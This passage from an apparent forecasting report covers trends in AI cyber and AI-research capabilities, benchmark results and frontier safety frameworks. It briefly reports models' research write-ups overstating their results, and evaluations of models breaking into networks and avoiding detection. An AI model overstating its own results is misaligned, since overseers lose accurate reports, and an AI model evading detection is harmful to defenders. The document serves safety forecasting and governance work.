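Six tasks is also a very small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of tasks of this length would have about a 5% chance of solving all six. So the result does not firmly establish that Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of eight hours, although it is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 42 minutes.

A larger token budget can't explain the jump, because AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Without this cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. Newer models benefit most from larger budgets, so the cap probably hid part of the improvement.

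A fair backtest should use only what a forecaster could have known at the time. AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February 2026, five months after Sonnet 4.5 was released. The eight-month estimate is closer to what was available in the autumn of 2025, and the forecast based on it was wrong by more than two and a half years.

Something similar happened in software. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that METR's best measured 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This increase amounted to more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,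 so the result was also compatible with almost no progress.

### Other estimates of the same trend

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured cyber time horizons separately. It used seven public benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. According to Clark, the 50% time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

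These figures assume a budget of two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a larger budget raised the time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's rate. A forecaster who applied a doubling time measured with small budgets to a target that assumes large ones would therefore predict a date ten months too late.

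An early version of the Lyptus estimate shows that the doubling time in such a result is more stable than the time horizon. In mid-2025, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% time horizon of six minutes for the best models. The later study found a similar doubling time for recent models, but a time horizon about 32 times longer. At five months per doubling, that increase should have taken about two years, but it took well under one year.

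Much of the difference may come from better measurement, since *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) lists weaknesses in the first version, such as giving each model only one attempt per task. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data similarly found that doubling times were much more stable than time horizons. The starting level is therefore a large source of error in a forecast, so forecasters should measure it again before extrapolating.

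Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

Seven months is much less than the roughly 16 months implied by AISI's 4.7-month trend in the backtest. This is probably partly because Mythos Preview was at the top of AISI's test, where a small change in the success rate greatly changes the time horizon. Epoch AI's index draws on more tests, including some that no model had come close to completing, so seven months is the better estimate of the size of the jump, though its interval is wide.

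The index mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. To assess how well they find new ones, Epoch AI had to rely on indirect evidence. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free model use to organisations that were searching for flaws, so the increase may largely reflect more searching. In the heavily audited software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

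There is now stronger evidence that frontier models can find new flaws. OpenAI's models chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities when they broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Epoch AI. This shows that models can find new flaws in a real attack, but one incident is not enough to estimate a growth rate.

### Cyber results since July 2026

By July 2026, the public tests were becoming too easy for the models. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a co-founder of the security company Armadin said that its AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He also said the tests were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

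Evaluators responded with harder tests, and some showed another large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
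| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The success rate on long scenarios more than doubled, while the rate for avoiding detection hardly changed. A forecaster who applied a single doubling time for cyber capability to both would have been wrong about at least one. Avoiding detection could now be the limiting step for an attack that needs to stay hidden.

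In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what the public versions will do. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

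Zero Energy went from unsolved to fully solved between two generations of models, so its success rates can't support a trend line. Costs and times are more informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models had a perfect success rate, but the newer one was 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. Evaluators can keep tracking cost per success after models solve a test every time.

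Forecasters can also use the lag between closed and open-weight models, which does not require time horizons. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

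They kept pace on at least some tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a June 2026 model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, four and five months after the June model.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match it between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. An open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy could come sooner, because GPT-6 Astra could already solve it. This forecast depends on only a few comparisons, but it doesn't require guessing when the next jump will come, because the model to be matched already exists.

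### Allowing for breaks in the trend

The usual statistical intervals are too narrow because they assume the trend will continue. In the backtest, AISI's leave-one-out range of 4.1 to 5.0 months per doubling gives a forecast of 20 to 25 months, but the actual time was 6 to 7 months.

Past revisions are a better guide to the uncertainty. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 in a single revision, a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 changed by a factor of about 1.3 when it adopted a new task suite. If the 4.7-month estimate could be off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, the range is 2.8 to 8 months per doubling, and the backtest forecast becomes 14 to 39 months. This range reflects the uncertainty better, but even 14 months is too slow.

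The forecaster can also allow for a sudden jump. If one model arrives seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, the early end of the range falls from 14 months to about 7. This shows that a realistic interval needs both an uncertain growth rate and a chance of jumps, but not that the method works, because the seven months come from the same event that the backtest covers. Cyber tests showed at least two large jumps in 2026, so it would be a mistake to treat jumps as rare.

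A forecaster can express uncertainty about the growth rate by assigning a weight to each of several possible doubling times. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 30 minutes and the target is 16 hours, which is five doublings away. The weights below are invented, and each forecast has a typical error of 25%.

| Doubling time | Weight | Forecast | Chance of reaching the target within 12 months | Within 24 months |
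|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 20% | 40 months | 0.3% | 5% |
| 4.7 months | 50% | 23.5 months | 3% | 53% |
| 2 months | 30% | 10 months | 79% | 100% |
| **Combined** | | | **25%** | **58%** |

Forecasters should combine the probabilities rather than the doubling times. The weighted average doubling time is 4.55 months, which would put the target 23 months away, with only a 3% chance of reaching it within a year. Combining the probabilities gives a 25% chance, almost all of it from the fast scenario. When safeguards take a year to build, this difference could decide whether work starts now.

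After a jump, a forecaster must judge whether growth will return to its old rate from a higher level or continue at a new, faster rate. A target three doublings away would take about 14 months to reach at the old doubling time of 4.7 months, but about four at the 1.3 months or so implied by the backtest. To tell which is right, the forecaster needs results from several later models on the same test, and AISI's test had already reached its ceiling. The autumn results suggest that rapid progress continued, but they come from different tests and can't establish a new doubling time. Until better data appear, both rates deserve some weight.

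Before Mythos Preview, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for general software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber. A forecaster with little cyber data could reasonably have used the software rate. Adding Mythos Preview changed the software figure only to 4.0 months. This small change is only weak evidence that the jump was specific to cyber, because one new model has limited influence on a trend fitted to many, and METR also had too few long tasks.

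Using the software trend would not have prevented the error, because at 4.2 months per doubling the backtest still gives about 21 months. The two trends come from many of the same models and similar methods, so their agreement should narrow a forecast only a little.

Fithian found that 30-minute software tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. If the same were true of cyber tasks, a model at 16 minutes could reach 30 minutes almost immediately. The remaining four doublings to eight hours would still take 19 months at AISI's faster rate. An early jump from a low level is therefore less surprising than it looks, but this explains little of the error in the backtest.

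### When not to fit a trend

Some data do not support a trend, because a time horizon has little meaning if longer tasks aren't much harder for the model. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This ruled out tests of video understanding, where models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones.

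The MIT results on office work would probably fail the same test. In late 2025, the success rate was 70% on one-hour tasks and 50% on week-long (40-hour) ones. That is a span of 5.3 doublings, so each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.17. For such tasks, it is better to forecast the success rate directly.

Human judgments of difficulty can fail in the same way. Irregular grouped its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard ones than on the Easy ones. A forecaster who assumed a model must master the Easy group before making progress on the Hard group would have been wrong.

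A forecaster also should not fit a trend when most scores are close to 0% or 100%, or when the target is far longer than the longest task in the test. AISI's longest cyber task takes 12 hours, so its data can't show when models will complete attacks that take an expert a month. A forecaster who extends the line that far assumes that month-long attacks pose no new difficulties, such as defenders who notice and respond.

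An exponential curve will fit any two frontier models' results perfectly, so two results are not enough to tell whether growth is exponential. Even with more models, the trend line is misleading if the tasks, computing budget or amount of searching changed between them, as happened with the vulnerability disclosures of spring 2026. The old and new results belong on separate charts unless evaluators have rerun several older models under the new conditions.

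In biology, the laboratory evidence is too limited to show even a basic trend, because the trial of novices gives only one main result, for models from mid-2025. Scores on written virology tests do form a trend, but it can't substitute for a trend in laboratory results. In such cases, a forecaster can use partial progress on each step, the size of past jumps in related skills and the judgment of several experts to estimate a probability for each deadline. The resulting range will be wide, and new direct tests will narrow it more than a more elaborate curve would.

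## A full example: forecasting automated AI research

There is more direct evidence about automated AI research than about most other hazards, but the results vary by task. In 2026, one model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, while other agents wrote research papers that experts firmly rejected. AI agents do well when someone else sets the problem and a score shows their progress, but poorly when they have to decide what is worth doing. Their abilities are not enough to replace AI researchers, but are probably already speeding up work at one or more AI companies.

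### Two questions instead of one

"When will AI automate AI research?" could be about what an AI system can do alone or about how fast a company's research moves. A forecaster needs a separate question for each, because the pace can change long before AI can do all of the research alone. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

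The question about ability might be: "In the first qualifying evaluation published by December 31, 2027, will an AI system working without human guidance write acceptable papers on at least half of the research questions it receives?" To qualify, an evaluation must use at least 20 unpublished questions and spend up to $10,000 on each. The graders must have worked on the same questions themselves, and "acceptable" means at least 4 on a six-point conference scale. These numbers are invented, but a much smaller evaluation would be easy to pass by luck. With 20 questions, a system that can write acceptable papers on only a quarter of them has about a 1.4% chance of passing.

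The question about pace might be "Will an outside assessment published by the same date estimate that a leading developer's models improved at least three times as fast over 12 months as they did between March 2024 and October 2025?" The question should specify the capability index and whether unreleased models count.

Anthropic's safety policy already has a similar test, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The words "expects" and "plausibly" leave a lot of room for judgement. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but in a securities filing that same week, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" it.

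### What the tests measured

In a September study, OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of AI agents into six phases of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI. Five correspond roughly to choosing problems, designing experiments, writing code, running and monitoring training, and judging results. The sixth is communication. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

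**Writing code and monitoring training.** OpenAI has the best data on these tasks because it can observe real work. In the September study, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's November estimate put the success rate on tasks of two to four hours at 46%, up from 23% in March. Agents still succeeded far more often at monitoring training than at writing code that serves finished models. Longer tasks also needed more help. Over the six months before the September study, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

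**Designing experiments.** *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. There are eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and the model can check its score on each as it works. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Both models and experts had 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

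Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that efficiency, a model needs about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

**Inventing a method.** *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen of Epoch AI, tested whether models could devise a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

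**Completing a whole project.** In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use per question and separate credits for computing. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only minor technical help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

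The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

**Choosing problems.** This task has the weakest evidence, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the uncertainty interval is about 50% to 70%, so the model may have barely beaten chance.

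In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than theirs would score badly. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and AI reviewers rated the resulting papers low on novelty and generality.

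| Task | Best recent evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | 60% agreement with researchers, against 77% for people | Rewards conventional choices |
| Designing experiments | 2.3 times experts' efficiency with a visible score; 15% and 2% of a human method's gain when inventing | Small tasks; a single invention |
| Writing code | 25% success on code that serves models; all engineering on two papers | Staff chose what to delegate |
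| Running and monitoring training | 79% success on monitoring | Same |
| Judging results | Both papers rejected | Two papers, and graders knew an AI wrote them |

A forecaster can't multiply these numbers to get an overall success rate, because only some of them are success rates. One is a ratio to human experts' performance, and another is a share of a gain.

### How all of these results can be true

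Part of the difference is that Opus 5.5 came out after the models in the other two experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the authors rejected. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it may have been about as good as the experts at designing experiments on tasks with a score. The same model failed when it had to judge for itself whether it was making progress.

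Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, a drop of about half is large enough to matter for a forecast. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 2.3 to about 1.1.

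The models in *TasteVal* also rarely needed a new idea. Among 540 submissions that the researchers classified, none contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't prove that models can't invent. The tasks may reward careful combination of known methods, in which case the results are weak evidence about the skill that Owen tested.

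The limiting step therefore seems to be making judgments without a score, both when choosing a problem and when deciding what a result means. Noticing flaws may be less of a problem. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents asked AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents added caveats and carried on. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

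Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model or tool is a less likely explanation. The result is also several model generations old by the standards of 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the autumn models.

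### What past forecasts and trends add

Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions in advance. Their median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, which looks reasonable given two rejections. The forecasters were much too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents resolved every error except one.

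Forecasts of overall pace have also been too low recently. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. But experts had overestimated how much AI would help software developers in METR's 2025 trial, so forecasters can't safely adjust all their estimates in the same direction.

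A general capability index such as ECI would have given poor warning. In *TasteVal*, efficiency at choosing experiments doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI until GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and with every 4.6 points after it. For a 14-point gain, the older relationship predicts a 1.9-fold improvement and the newer one an 8.2-fold improvement. ECI and efficiency remained highly correlated throughout, but a forecast fitted to the earlier models would have missed most of the rise.

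Extrapolations differ depending on the measure. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), while their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. One likely reason is that progress on such tasks slows the longer one works on them. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a slightly better model can reach the same score in half the time. Forecasts of how much computing AI will save should use the faster trend, and forecasts of how good its results will be should use the slower one.

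### How much partial automation speeds up research

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for the unchanged part and s/k for the rest, so

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

| | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work (s = 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
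| Nine-tenths of the work (s = 0.9) | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If AI handles half the work, making that half a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster speeds up the whole only slightly. Extending AI to more of the work would help much more, but the remaining tasks are the ones AI does worst.

Success rates have a nonlinear effect on k. Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to explain a three-hour task to an agent and check the result, and does the task from scratch if the agent fails. At March's 23% success rate, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, a speed-up of only 1.07. At October's 46% it is 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4. At 90% it would be 0.8 hours, a speed-up of 3.75. Agents can therefore seem nearly useless for a long time and then quickly begin to save a lot of work.

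The formula leaves out limits on computing power. If experiments take up half of a project's calendar time and the chips run no faster, making everything else 5.3 times faster makes the whole project only 1.7 times faster (1 / [0.5 + 0.5/5.3]). OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits ease.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. But researchers who can get code with little effort will try more variations, and can leave agents running overnight. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. These changes can make the gain larger than the formula predicts, though time spent checking large amounts of agent output can make it smaller.

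The formula also applies only when the AI does the same research faster. An AI that picks better experiments learns more from each one, which is like having a larger computing budget. In the example above, experiments take half of the calendar time. If better choices cut that half by a factor of 2.3, the project would run 1.4 times as fast, even with no other automation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

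METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and seeing internal data on staffing, computing and unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

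The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The difference matters for forecasting because, if the earlier scores were too low, later progress would look faster than it was.

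METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind agents do best. METR's estimate of the pace deserves fairly high weight because METR published a measurement and its range. The 80% figure is harder to rely on because outsiders can't examine the reasons for it.

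Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Suppose that more computing and better software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Software progress depends on labour and on computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling software progress with the same computing takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

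The last column of the table shows the smallest share of researchers' work that AI would have to take over, even if it did that work instantly. This share is calculated with the partial-automation formula.

| Overall pace, if AI caused all of the change | Software progress | Researchers' labour | Smallest share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 61% |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 69% |
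| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 89% |

The 89% figure is hard to reconcile with agents that fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, though the failure rate comes from OpenAI and the acceleration figure from Anthropic. Better choice of experiments could explain some of the gap. If AI also made experiments 2.3 times as efficient, labour would have to rise only 3.9-fold (9 / 2.3), which would require AI to do at least 74% of the work. Alternatively, the true acceleration due to AI may be closer to the figure in the top row than to the one in the bottom row.

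Cotra's own estimate is a labour speed-up of around 10-fold, because good ideas become harder to find as research advances. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because METR's May review gave several reasons to distrust an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, including its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

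### Will the acceleration compound?

Forecasters who accept that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic can still disagree by years about what happens next. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that the acceleration can compound. As Jaffe and Sherburn explain, its forecasting model is highly sensitive to how quickly AI's research judgment improves once AI does all the coding. Forecasters had to rely on expert opinion for that rate until *TasteVal* measured part of it. With the values that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, was using in August 2026, the model gives a 46% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before 2030. Those values predate METR's assessment. Cotra argues that the assessment implies much earlier dates, and that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration puts superintelligence within a year.

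AI progress could compound if better AI improves the research that produces the next AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis.

Forecasts based on bottlenecks start with the parts of research that AI does not speed up. Jaffe and Sherburn describe one such model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Cunningham's group used reported productivity gains to estimate the actual effect at about 9%. If that estimate is right, acceleration would fade unless companies kept adding computing power or staff.

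Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into both models, calling the results naive extrapolations.

| Model | Before | With *TasteVal*'s trend |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model: chance that better research judgment alone makes progress ever faster | 51% | 88% |
| AI Futures Model: median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Bottleneck model, AI runs the whole laboratory | Not self-sustaining | Self-sustaining for most plausible values |
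| Bottleneck model, a third of spending still goes to people | Not self-sustaining | Self-sustaining only for high values, and never if experiments take more than about 30% of spending |

The AI Futures results assume that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments, which *TasteVal* did not measure. The bottleneck results depend on whether laboratories still need people. Both sets of results therefore depend on the limiting step. If models learn to judge research without a score, the two approaches give similar forecasts. Otherwise, the bottleneck model is probably more accurate.

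The most useful observation would be whether the pace itself keeps rising while computing grows at its old rate. If an index used to gain 10 points a year, a steady double pace would add 20 points over the next year, while a pace that climbs smoothly from double to quadruple would add about 29. After six months the two paths would be only 2 points apart (10 and 12), too little to distinguish them. METR's interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8, would correspond to 15 to 28 points on this scale, so even a full year of data might barely be enough to tell the two paths apart.

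Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment on a large scale could give an earlier answer. If agents' success on delegated tasks kept rising while experts kept rejecting their papers, judgment would look like a lasting bottleneck. If experts started to accept the papers, the case for compounding would be much stronger.

### Writing down the forecast

The forecaster can now weight each possibility and estimate answers to both questions. The numbers below are judgments based on this evidence, and are conditional on someone publishing a qualifying evaluation and assessment.

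| Scenario to the end of 2027 | Weight | Ability: half of papers acceptable | Pace: at least three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration compounds | 35% | 75% | 70% |
| Pace stays near double | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| Bottlenecks slow progress | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| **Combined** | | **44%** | **29%** |

The weight on compounding is below one half because nobody has yet published a measurement of the pace rising a second time. It isn't much lower because recent forecasts of AI's effect on research have been too cautious and METR found nothing that would obviously stop compounding. The forecast for ability is higher than the one for pace because writing an acceptable paper is much easier than tripling a leading company's rate of progress.

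If there is a 60% chance that someone publishes a large enough evaluation, the probability of a recorded yes on ability is 0.6 × 44%, or about 26%. The forecaster should report all three numbers.

The forecaster should also record in advance what would change the forecast. Suppose the pace measured in mid-2027 is 2.5 times the old rate, and the forecaster considers that result four times as likely under compounding as under either alternative. The weight on compounding would then rise from 35% to 68%, and the forecast for ability from 44% to 60%.

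## Setting thresholds, margins and testing schedules

A developer needs forecasts mainly to decide when to start work on safeguards. It does this by choosing an alert level, the score at which fuller testing and preparation begin. Before the jumps of 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer that tests twice a year and needs three months to prepare should set the alert level at about a quarter of the capability threshold. The level should be much lower to allow for measurement error, weak elicitation and sudden jumps. Companies' published rules mostly leave the size of the margin between the alert level and the threshold to the companies' judgment.

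### What companies and the EU require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

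Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by expected harm. Under the September 2025 wording quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

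Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, none of them for cyber capabilities. They cover helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping skilled teams make new ones, misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The original policy was stricter, since according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

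Some of these voluntary documents now have legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

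The July 2025 version of the Code goes further than the companies on margins and forecasts. Signatories must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, and must estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it complies, mentions "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's schedule for reviewing reports on its models.

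| | When a new assessment is due | Safety margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable release, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No set size | The automated research threshold counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes |
| OpenAI | Before deployment; under EU rules, a review of its reports at least every six months, and a revision if further training changes a model's capabilities | "Appropriate", no set size | No dates for the published risk tiers |
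| EU Code of Practice | Reports on the most capable models at least every six months | Required; the developer chooses the size | Required for risk tiers not yet reached |

Google DeepMind comes closest to using an alert level. Its February 2025 framework described early-warning tests with a score meant to show that a model might cross a threshold before the next round of testing.

Stelling's group, most of them at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores apply to documents from 2025, not to companies' practices, and several of the documents have changed since. But vague thresholds are a practical problem for forecasters, who can't calculate a margin below a threshold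 that has no number. Someone first has to decide which measurable result, such as an eight-hour time horizon on cyber tasks, is close enough to what the threshold describes.

### What should trigger a test

A developer can use a general measure, such as training compute or the ECI, to decide when a model needs safeguards. Compute has the advantage that the developer knows it before training ends. From October 2024, Anthropic required comprehensive tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of post-training improvements.

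In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, fourfold growth would take 7.6 months (12 × log 4 / log 9). If progress were twice as fast, it would take 3.8 months, so a trigger based on compute, unlike a fixed calendar, automatically brings tests forward when progress accelerates. However, specialised training can add a hazardous skill with very little compute, and a large training run may improve other skills but not the hazardous one.

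The alternative is to test every model directly in each hazard domain. This catches narrow spikes in ability, but only in domains that have a test. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

A two-stage scheme uses the general index to decide which models take the direct test. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a dangerous level of ability, and that the direct test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A high cutoff on the index sends 15 models to the direct test, 7 of them dangerous. A low cutoff sends 30, including 9 of the dangerous models, but misses the tenth, which is specialised.

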